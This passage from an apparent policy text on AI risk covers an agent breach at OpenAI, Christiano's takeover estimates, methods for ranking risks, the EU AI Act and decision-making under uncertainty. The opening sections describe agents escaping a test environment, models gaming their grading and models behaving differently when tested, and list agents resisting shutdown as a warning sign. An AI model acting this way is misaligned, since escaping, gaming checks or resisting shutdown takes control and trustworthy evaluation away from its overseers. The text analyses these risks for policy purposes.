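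Sceptics see an ordinary security failure. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, told Booth that test environments of this kind are notoriously insecure and that OpenAI's was not truly sealed off. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect important systems from the internet. OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards it uses for released products and asked the agents to practise hacking. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the behaviour, but warns that better monitoring does not remove a model's tendency to misbehave.

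The choice between these readings affects how much the breach should raise an estimate of the danger. Suppose someone began with a 5% estimate that AI will escape control catastrophically this century. If a breach like this had an 80% chance of happening by now in a world heading for catastrophe and a 40% chance in a safe one, the estimate should rise to about 9.5% (0.04 ÷ 0.42). If careless security instead made the breach 75% likely even in a safe world, the estimate should rise only to about 5.3% (0.04 ÷ 0.7525).

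The sceptics' explanation accounts well for how the agents got out, but less well for why so many of them joined in. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because carelessness at a leading company is one way the third link could hold, and commercial pressure could make such carelessness more common.

Better evidence about the cause would help settle the dispute. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside researchers need to run the same models in similar situations, read full records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. They could also retrain models without parts of that data. The problem would look fixable if the cheating disappeared when they removed a few faulty training exercises, but the second link would look stronger if it came back in every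 version.

### Paul Christiano's warning

The breach contributed to the alarm of September 2026, and expert warnings continued through the autumn. The most detailed came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models from human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" and nobody can stop them (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

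A few days later, he said in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk of a takeover within the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within that year at about one in three if companies don't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these two figures imply that a superintelligent system built within the year would have roughly a 30% chance of taking over. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

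Christiano gave reasons that other people can examine. He expects AI systems to speed up AI research, perhaps so fast that people lose control of what they are building. Pausing could put a company at a disadvantage, because security is too weak to stop others from stealing its models or methods. He also doubts that companies' risk assessments are good enough to show when things are going wrong. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) also reports his concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said at the same lectures that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

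Christiano knows the technology extremely well, and auditors could check what he says about present security weaknesses, but his 10% figure is a personal judgement. It is far above the 2026 panel's median, which was 1% by 2030 even with rapid progress. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. The panel also answered before the breach. Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which gives him access to information but also ties him to one of the companies he was warning about, although he said he was speaking as a private citizen.

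### What should change the estimate

Because the chain has separate links, people can say in advance which observations would strengthen or weaken each one.

| Link | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agents | Agents run long research projects, including AI research, with almost no human help | Progress stalls for several years despite more spending |
| Different goals | Agents in ordinary use seek money, computing power or protection from shutdown that their task does not require | Outside researchers find the cause of the cheating, and it stays away in later models, even when those models can't tell that they are in a test |
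| No correction | Victims keep discovering escapes before the developer does | Companies quickly catch misbehaviour that outside testers have planted without warning |
| Large-scale harm | Agents keep operating on computers that nobody can find or switch off | Realistic exercises show that defenders can shut out even very capable agents |

The 2023 project looked for questions of this kind that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, get resources and avoid being switched off. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would probably close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned forecaster. Several results supporting the same view would close more of it, particularly if both sides had agreed beforehand on what each result would mean.

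A year without disaster is much weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After one quiet year, the chance that it is 10% falls only from 50% to about 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.899).

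## Ranking AI risks against one another

A government that has estimated the dangers from deepfakes, chatbots, AI-assisted attacks and loss of control still has to decide which to work on first. It could follow public concern or ask experts for a ranking. American environmental regulators compared the two approaches in the 1980s, and the problems they ran into also apply to AI.

### Thirty-one environmental problems

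In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked about 75 of its managers and specialists to compare 31 problems that it normally handled separately, from smog to oil spills. They published their rankings in *Unfinished Business* (1987). Richard Morgenstern (1987), who ran the agency's policy analysis office, describes their method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*.

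The staff split into four groups, which ranked the problems by cancer risk, other health risks, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damage to buildings. They considered only the risk that remained under existing controls. They had hoped to rely mainly on data, but much of what they needed didn't exist. They had reasonable data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants and little or none on hundreds of others. They had to guess whether those 30 were the worst or only a small part of the problem.

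No problem ranked high in all four groups. The results also differed sharply from opinion polls of the time.

| Problem | Staff ranking | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | High | High |
| Pesticides in food | High | Medium | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |

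The EPA's priorities followed public opinion more closely than its own staff's assessment, mainly because voters complained to Congress, Congress passed a law about each problem, and the agency spent its budget carrying out those laws. In a sequel, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a panel of 39 outside scientists, engineers and managers called this approach "reactive" and recommended aiming at the greatest opportunities to reduce risk. Congress's auditors agreed in GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), which urged the government to rely less on public perceptions when setting budgets.

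The mismatch doesn't prove that the money was wasted. Morgenstern points out that some risks, such as industrial water pollution, looked low because the EPA had spent years controlling them. But the risks from waste sites looked low even though the agency had made no similar effort there.

The public's ranking didn't come only from ignorance either. In polls from the mid-1980s, 76% of Americans called chemical waste disposal a very serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health, so many were worried about other people's neighbourhoods. The staff agreed that some sites were very dangerous to the few people who lived nearby, but a ranking by national totals gives little weight to a severe harm that falls on a small group. But the staff saw the danger of global warming well before most of the public did.

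### The values inside an expert ranking

Experts can't rank risks without deciding what counts as harm. Paul Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that whoever controls the definition of risk also controls which solution looks rational. Science News' *Risky Business* gives one of his examples, the choice between counting deaths and counting lost years of life. Suppose wrong medical advice from chatbots kills 100 people who would each have lived another 8 years, and chatbots that encourage self-harm kill 20 teenagers who would each have lived another 65. The medical advice causes more deaths, but the encouragement of self-harm causes more lost years of life (1,300 against 800), and medical knowledge doesn't determine which measure to use.

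The way experts group risks also affects how they rank them. Hammitt, in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, points out that air pollution might rank near the top as a single item, but some of its components would rank low if listed separately. Similarly, "AI-enabled crime" would probably rank higher than "AI-enabled insurance fraud", because the first category includes the second.

Hammitt also explains why the largest risk isn't always the best place to spend money. Suppose one danger kills 1,000 people a year and another kills 100. If an extra $10 million would save 5 people from the first and 40 from the second, the money should go to the smaller danger. He therefore prefers to rank actions instead of risks when the aim is to reduce harm efficiently. But this takes much more information, because it requires estimates of each action's cost and effect. For many AI dangers nobody has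 those figures, so a ranking of risks may have to be a rough substitute.

Expert rankings can still be useful despite these objections, which give experts a reason to publish their measure, categories and assumptions so that others can see whether a different choice would change the order. Experts also can't control how their rankings are used politically. People who wanted every environmental rule to pass a cost-benefit test later used the EPA's 1987 report to support their case.

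### Probability times severity

The standard way to put different risks on one scale is to calculate the expected harm:

**expected harm = probability × severity**

Suppose AI voice scams cost 500,000 people $1,000 each every year. This harm is practically certain, so the expected harm is $500 million a year. Suppose also that an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid would cost $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Its expected harm is $10 billion a year, so it ranks far above the scams. But if the chance is 0.01%, the expected harm falls to $100 million a year and the scams rank first.

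Informed people do disagree this much about rare AI disasters. After sceptical and concerned forecasters debated existential catastrophe in 2023, their probability estimates were more than a hundredfold apart. A single ordered list hides that disagreement, so it is more honest to rank the grid attack first if its annual probability is above 0.05% (1 in 2,000) and second if it is below.

The formula also needs a common unit of harm. It works fairly well for comparing two kinds of financial loss, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate how many dollars of fraud are as bad as one rigged election. And it treats one vast disaster as no worse than many small accidents that add up to the same total harm.

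### What 272 specialists thought

The most ambitious attempt to rank AI risks is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. It used a list of 24 risks that Peter Slattery, one of the study's researchers, and his colleagues had distilled from 1,725 entries in 74 earlier lists.

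For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

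These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | What it covers | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI systems able to deceive, design weapons or spread copies of themselves | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states that race to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
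| Weapons and cyberattacks | People who use AI to develop or use weapons, including malware | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | A few groups that gain most of AI's power and benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | AI systems that spread errors unintentionally | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, five were still above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Mitigations lowered the estimates most for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, by about 10 percentage points each. The experts may have thought these dangers easier to reduce, or the estimates may have fallen further because they started higher. The researchers described the mitigations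 in one sentence, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind from one another.

The panel also judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. People who fly or take medicines also depend on engineers and regulators for their safety, but aviation and pharmaceuticals have mandatory standards and established liability rules, which AI mostly lacks.

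### Testing the ranking

The order within the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. It is safer to conclude that the panel thought all five could do great damage.

The probabilities look high, since each of the 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The researchers warn against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, because catastrophes would probably be correlated and the researchers never asked for a combined figure. Under that assumption, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 71% with mitigations (1 − 0.95²⁴) and about 89% or more under business as usual. If the catastrophes all tended to happen together, the combined chance could be as low as that of the most likely one, about 21.5%.

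The answer format may have raised the lowest figures, because people who have to spread 100 points over five boxes may put a few in each to show uncertainty. The averages could also reflect a worried minority. If one expert in ten answers 50% and the rest answer zero, the average is 5%.

The word "catastrophic" also covers very unequal harms. US agencies often value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which puts a million deaths at over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that threshold. An expert who expects AI to cause an expensive series of cyberattacks could therefore give the same answer as one who expects a million deaths. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the harms already cost more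 than $10 billion each year. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, who used a threshold of around 800 million deaths, gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel's 10% figures should not be read as a 10% chance of mass death.

The panellists were partly self-selected. Some signed up through a public form, and of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 20% completed the survey. The panellists also chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. The researchers point out that specialists may be especially worried about the danger they chose to study. The ranking therefore compares ratings from different groups of people, some of whom may rate risks more severely than others. A small set of risks that every panellist rated would have shown how much these differences affected the ranking.

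The panel is still useful because it shows that many people who work on AI risks consider a wide range of them serious, and because others can check the panelists' written reasons. But it is weak evidence for any particular percentage.

### What comes to an expert's mind

The researchers also asked all panellists to choose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralisation, deliberate disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity.

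Part of that gap could arise because some risks come to mind more readily than others. An expert in cyberattacks may know little about research on overreliance but see colleagues accept a chatbot's mistakes every week. Experts would then be using the availability heuristic much as laypeople do, at least outside their own specialty.

But the two questions also differed in who answered and what they measured. All the panellists chose their top concerns, while only those who claimed relevant knowledge rated the severity of overreliance. A panellist might also reasonably worry most about a moderate harm that is nearly certain, or one that the severity scale doesn't capture well, such as people gradually losing the ability to think for themselves. To test for salience, researchers could show half of a group of experts recent news stories about one risk, then ask the whole group both questions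 about the same risks. Until then, a minister who asks experts what worries them shouldn't assume that they are ranking risks by severity.

### How the European Union sorts AI by use

The European Union's AI Act sorts many AI systems into tiers according to what people use them for.

| Tier | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, most emotion recognition at work or school, nudification apps | Banned |
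| High risk | Software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or helps judges decide cases | Risk management, documentation and human oversight, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, or label the content |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, most video games | No special duties |

This ranking is by category, so nobody has to calculate the expected harm of each product. A company can usually tell which tier its software falls in from the software's purpose, although some systems on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if they perform only a narrow task and pose no significant risk.

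The drawback of the EU AI Act's risk tiers is that legislators have to foresee dangerous uses. A companion chatbot would normally fall in the transparency tier, where the main requirement is to tell users that it isn't human. That does little to protect a user in distress. The European Commission can add new high-risk uses within the areas the Act already covers, but a harm has to become visible first.

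### How it sorts models by capability

General-purpose models don't fit these tiers well, because the same model can write a recipe, screen job applicants and help a hacker. The Act therefore has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category by default if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users.

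The 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, explains what makes a risk systemic. The risk must meet all three of these criteria:

- It is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.
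- It can spread at scale to the products and services that use the model.

The Code also lists features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic, such as harm that grows with the model's abilities or number of users, happens very quickly, sets off further harms, is hard to reverse, or can be caused by a few people. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, but each company decides what levels of capability make each risk unacceptable.

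These four match much of what the Delphi panel feared from dangerous capabilities and weapons, but they don't include competitive dynamics or power centralisation, both in the panel's top five. A company can test whether its model helps a hacker, but testing its own model can't fix a race between companies. The Delphi researchers suggest that competition policy and labour protections are better suited to problems of this kind.

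### Use or capability?

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) compares ways of deciding what a law should cover. A law based on use can target a particular harm, such as discrimination in court decisions, but new uses keep appearing. A law based on capability holds up better as technology changes but can cover too much. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but only the robot is likely to crush somebody. Schuett recommends combining use and capability, along with the technical method if it affects the risk. He thinks a list of uses would be less helpful for AI that can do almost anything.

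The harms documented so far support combining rules on how AI is used with rules on what models can do. Biased hiring depends on where an employer uses the software, and a fairly simple program can cause it. Help with a biological weapon depends much more on what the model can do, and a list of approved uses won't stop an attacker. A rule based on use also applies only once someone puts the model to that use, which may be too late if the danger is that agents escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

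The EU's threshold treats the amount of computing used to train a model as a stand-in for its capability. A company can calculate this amount before it releases the model. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold will miss some models that are more capable than those it originally caught. The threshold also covers only general-purpose models, so it leaves out specialised biology models even if they would be useful to an attacker. Direct tests of dangerous abilities would be a better basis for the ranking, provided that outsiders can check them.

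### Asking citizens to weigh the risks

Both EU rankings rely on officials, companies and experts to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) tried a way to include the general public. In June 2025 they gave 488 German adults a story about a tenant and a landlord who each consult an AI system about their rights. When the two can't agree, another AI system settles the dispute without a human judge.

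Participants described in their own words the risks and benefits of using AI for legal advice and for settling disputes, said whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and explained why. The researchers sorted the answers about legal advice into 17 kinds of risk and 8 kinds of benefit. AI errors were the most common worry for both uses. The lack of a human element came third for advice and second for settling disputes, where people missed qualities such as empathy. The main benefits were practical, such as getting help with documents and saving time and money. Some participants would accept AI only if lawyers supervised it, a condition that a simple rating of risk would not have revealed.

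Under the law, AI that settles disputes is high-risk and AI that advises citizens is not, but the participants judged the two uses almost identically. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the benefits outweigh the risks was 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for settling disputes, just above the midpoint.

This doesn't show that the EU chose the wrong tiers. A riskier use can also be more beneficial, leaving the balance of risk and benefit the same. Participants read about both uses in a single story, which may have encouraged similar answers. A rental dispute is also less serious than a criminal trial. People who considered AI fair were more willing to accept its risks, so some answers may reflect a general attitude to AI more than a judgement about the particular use.

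The method is better at finding out what people value than at measuring danger. Participants can say how much a human hearing matters to them, but they can't be expected to know how often a legal chatbot invents a law. Regulators could ask experts to estimate the error rates, and citizens which combinations of error, cost and human supervision they would accept. If the citizens' answers changed a use's rank, the regulator would know that the dispute was about values and that more technical testing alone wouldn't settle it.

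## Deciding when the evidence is incomplete

A government that knows which AI danger looks worst still has to decide whether to act now, wait for better evidence or do nothing. It usually has to decide before anyone can estimate well how likely the danger is. Government advisers disagree about which rule should guide the decision, which causes much of the argument over AI policy.

### Four rival rules

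Some people think governments should wait until someone has demonstrated a harm. ITIF took this position in 2023, recommending that governments start with existing laws on health care, finance, privacy and other areas, and find out over time where those laws were inadequate. This works well when a harm is visible and repairable. Fraud is illegal whatever tools the fraudster uses, and legislators who wait can aim at the actual problem. But with some dangers, the first demonstration would be the disaster itself. Waiting also assumes there will be time to respond. ITIF expected plenty, because it thought AI would not surpass humans for a very long time, if ever. That assumption is much less safe now that AI agents work for days on hard technical projects.

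Others would compare expected costs with expected benefits, whether or not anyone has been hurt yet. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2020), Graham draws on his time running the White House office that reviews federal regulations to argue that this kind of analysis has a reputation for blocking rules but has also protected and advanced rules that save lives. The analysis has the great merit of putting deaths from inaction and the costs of overreaction on the same scale, but the numbers are hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the probability of disaster is only one of the unknowns. They add that nobody can say how large the effects of restricting AI would be, or even whether the restrictions would make a catastrophe less likely.

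Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone action against a serious threat. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI under international law and discusses whether it requires governments to act or only justifies their choice to act. Stricter versions also require anyone proposing a risky activity to prove that it is safe. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, lists this shift in the burden of proof as one of the principle's four usual components, along with preventive action, a search for alternatives and more public participation.

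Precaution makes most sense when damage is irreversible. Its main problem is that it can do harm too. In the late 1970s, American regulators considered banning nitrites from cured meat because they can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. As Hansen and Tickner recount, regulators instead cut the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the carcinogens from forming. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon had no confirmable levels of these carcinogens.

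Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm from any source and recover from it. Many of the measures they propose, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, are "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they point out that automatic tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

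The essay is a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is different because its abilities can surprise even its developers. If he is right, society may not know what to prepare for. Resilience also depends on people being able to recover, which they could not do after a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

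### A threshold for action

A simple formula helps to show what these camps disagree about. A measure is worth taking when

**p × L × e > C**

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss it would cause, e is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and C is the cost of the measure, including any harm it does. Dividing both sides by L × e gives C ÷ (L × e), the lowest probability that justifies acting.

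Suppose a country's banks are about to let AI agents run their payment systems, and some engineers fear that the agents could all fail at once. A collapse would cost $200 billion. A separate backup system would cost $2 billion and avert half the loss. The backup is worth its cost if the chance that the danger is real is above a threshold of 2% (2 ÷ (200 × 0.5)). If officials think the chance is 5%, the backup has an expected benefit of $5 billion, $3 billion more than it costs.

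The officials should question their estimate of e as carefully as their estimate of p. If the backup shared most of the agents' faults and averted only 5% of the loss, the threshold would rise to 20%.

Even a terrible danger does not justify a measure that would not reduce it. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) illustrates this with a climate model. In the model, people should pollute less if pollution makes a catastrophe sufficiently more likely. If the catastrophe is equally likely whatever they do, they should accept more pollution now, because holding back would gain them nothing.

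### What waiting is worth

Suppose the officials could also wait a year before deciding and spend $50 million on a trial that would show for certain whether the agents can fail together. There is a 95% chance that the trial would find no danger, which would save them the $2 billion cost of the backup. If it did find a danger, they would then build the backup and avert $100 billion in losses. If nothing can go wrong during the year, the expected gain from waiting is $4.85 billion (0.05 × (100 − 2) − 0.05), compared with $3 billion from building the backup immediately.

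Information is worth getting only if it could change the decision. Suppose the trial would miss a real danger half the time. A clean result would then lower the officials' estimate from 5% to about 2.6% (0.025 ÷ 0.975), still above the 2% threshold. They would build the backup whatever the trial found, so they should not wait for it. Tests of AI can also miss real dangers, since some models detect that they are being tested and may behave differently.

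Waiting can also remove options. If the banks dismantle their old systems during the year and lay off the people who ran them, a backup built later might avert only a fifth of the loss. In that case, building it now would be better than waiting. But the officials could make the banks keep the old systems running until the trial is over. If that cost $300 million, it would be better than either building the backup now or waiting without the old systems.

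| Policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Build the backup now | $3 billion |
| Wait for a perfect trial, with nothing lost in the meantime | $4.85 billion |
| Wait for the trial while the banks dismantle their old systems | $1.85 billion |
| Wait for the trial, but make the banks keep their old systems | $4.55 billion |

Pindyck explains that irreversible damage is a reason to act early, while spending that can't be recovered is a reason to wait. He couldn't say which mattered more for climate change. Studies that ignored catastrophes tended to favour moving slowly. Those that included them favoured stricter policy, but they had largely assumed the catastrophes instead of inferring them from evidence. Anyone who applies the formula to loss of control faces the same problem.

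The adviser who suggested stockpiling swine flu vaccine in 1976 was also trying to keep an option open, since officials could hold back stored vaccine but could not undo 40 million vaccinations. Hansen and Tickner report that, by some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control discussed the idea with a few committee members during a break. They feared that stockpiled vaccine would reach people too late. In the 1957 pandemic, only about a quarter of the doses had been given before massive outbreaks began.

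### Learning by waiting or by using

Waiting doesn't help if people can discover a danger only by using the technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that can learn about risks over time, and finds that it should adopt the technology gradually. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans) considers regulators who learn from real-world use. It finds that faster adoption is generally better in that case, because harms come to light sooner and regulators can respond.

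Each model suits different dangers. Real use showed how companion chatbots can fail in long conversations, but nobody should release an AI system that might escape human control just to find out whether it does.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares too little about harm to society or gains too much from success. Nobody can reverse an expansion. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best possible guarantee against the worst case. The limit caps how far the company may expand in each period, and the regulator sets it using the latest evidence.

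The company can always go slower than the cap. If a company with so much to gain holds back, it probably has a reason that society would share. The regulator therefore doesn't have to rely on what the company says. This is useful because, as *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out, companies that disagree with regulators have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully.

The proof assumes a regulator that acts in society's interest and can measure how far the technology has expanded. Real regulators would have to decide whether to cap an AI system's computing power, number of users or abilities, and a company could increase whichever of these they left uncapped.

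### How often have alarms been false?

Critics of precaution say that it leads governments to regulate minor or imaginary risks. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to find alleged examples. They collected 88 and compared each claim with the scientific evidence, starting with reviews by international bodies. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and there was strong later evidence of safety. The full list appears in Hansen and Tickner.

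| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, delays in approving food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

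This is good evidence that many of the critics' favourite examples are weak. It doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken, because the cases are not a random sample of regulations and most came from a few publications by people looking for overreaction. The result also depends on how the unsettled cases turn out. Among the 32 alarms the researchers classed as real or false, one in eight was false. If every unsettled alarm also proved false, the share would be more than half (36 of 64).

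Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputes some of the "real" verdicts too. He argues that the researchers treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. The researchers' definition also leaves out harm from fears that regulators rejected. The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine scare, for example, counts only as an "unregulated alarm".

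Some false alarms did more harm than others. The swine flu programme cost the federal government over $100 million, and the lawsuits that followed probably cost about as much again. The saccharin decision led to a warning label and encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. Hansen and Tickner conclude that a false alarm does less damage when people have alternatives. By that reasoning, wrongly delaying one AI model for a few months would usually do less damage than wrongly banning a whole class of models.

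### The cost of misdirected rules

A rule can waste money even when the danger is real. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected estimates for 587 American measures, from vaccinations to pollution controls. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxin control. At those medians, the money that saves one year of life through toxin control could save about 147 years through medicine.

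In a summary for NCPA, another think tank, Tengs gives the example of controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. The controls cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life a decade, which works out to at least $28 million per life.

In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and Graham calculated that moving money to the most efficient ones would save 60,200 more lives a year. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Heinzerling (2002) found that 79 of the follow-up's 90 environmental measures had never taken effect. The calculation nevertheless seems to have treated at least 59 of those as partly or fully in force, and so to have reallocated money that nobody was spending.

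Tengs replied that, according to experts, companies might have adopted some of the measures voluntarily. Heinzerling doubts that companies would volunteer for such expensive controls. She also objects that the studies left out benefits other than lives saved, such as protecting the environment.

The 60,200 figure is therefore poor evidence that environmental rules were leading to more deaths. Even in the original calculation, less than 2% of the gain could come from reallocating money within the Environmental Protection Agency. The huge variation in cost per year of life saved is harder to dismiss. This variation also supports Graham's case for weighing costs and benefits, because regulators often rejected the most expensive toxin controls for costing more than they were worth.

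AI laws can be misdirected in the same way, and the regular reminders that New York requires from companion chatbots may be an example.

### Making evidence the first goal

Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for strong evidence before regulating AI can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it private. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies may also avoid writing dangers down, because a victim's lawyer could use the document in court.

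Research has gaps because some harms are much easier to measure than others. A tester can quickly spot a chatbot insulting an ethnic group, but may miss subtler bias in how the chatbot describes people. Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

They answer by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules that would produce better evidence. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for such evidence-seeking regulation.

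| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Build public expertise (1) | A government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Make developers document their work (9) | Registration of advanced models, basic information about them, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security measures, computing use, shutdown procedures |
| Let others use the documents (2) | Access for the public and regulators, comparison with other developers' documents in court |
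| Bring problems to light (3) | Labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports |

By their count, the European Union fully met nine of these goals in February 2025, and Britain and the United States met one each. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since added several at the state level.

Some object that all this would cost too much. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are usually much cheaper than substantive ones, and that leading developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding items. But small companies have made no such promises and have fewer people to do the work. The government would also need staff who can understand the reports in order to learn anything from them.

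Critics also worry that temporary or modest rules will become permanent and grow stricter. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is a fair reply, but reports about incidents and risks mostly provide evidence of harm and little evidence of the benefits people would lose under a stricter rule, so governments should also pay for research on those benefits.

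Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about rules becoming permanent when those rules let governments decide which models companies may release. They compare such rules to the American government's restrictions on encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. The example shows that governments can restrict a valuable technology by mistake and later lift the restrictions. It is a weaker argument against reporting rules, which Kapoor and Narayanan support. Legislators could reduce the risk of rules becoming permanent by having each one expire unless they renew it.

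### Choosing an instrument

Some policy instruments need much stronger evidence than others, because they do more damage if the danger turns out to be minor.

| Instrument | What regulators need to know first | Cost if the danger is minor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which companies to ask | Paperwork | Companies can write vague documents |
| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident | Paperwork | Something has to go wrong first |
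| Independent testing | Which abilities to test | Fees and some delay | Models may behave differently in tests |
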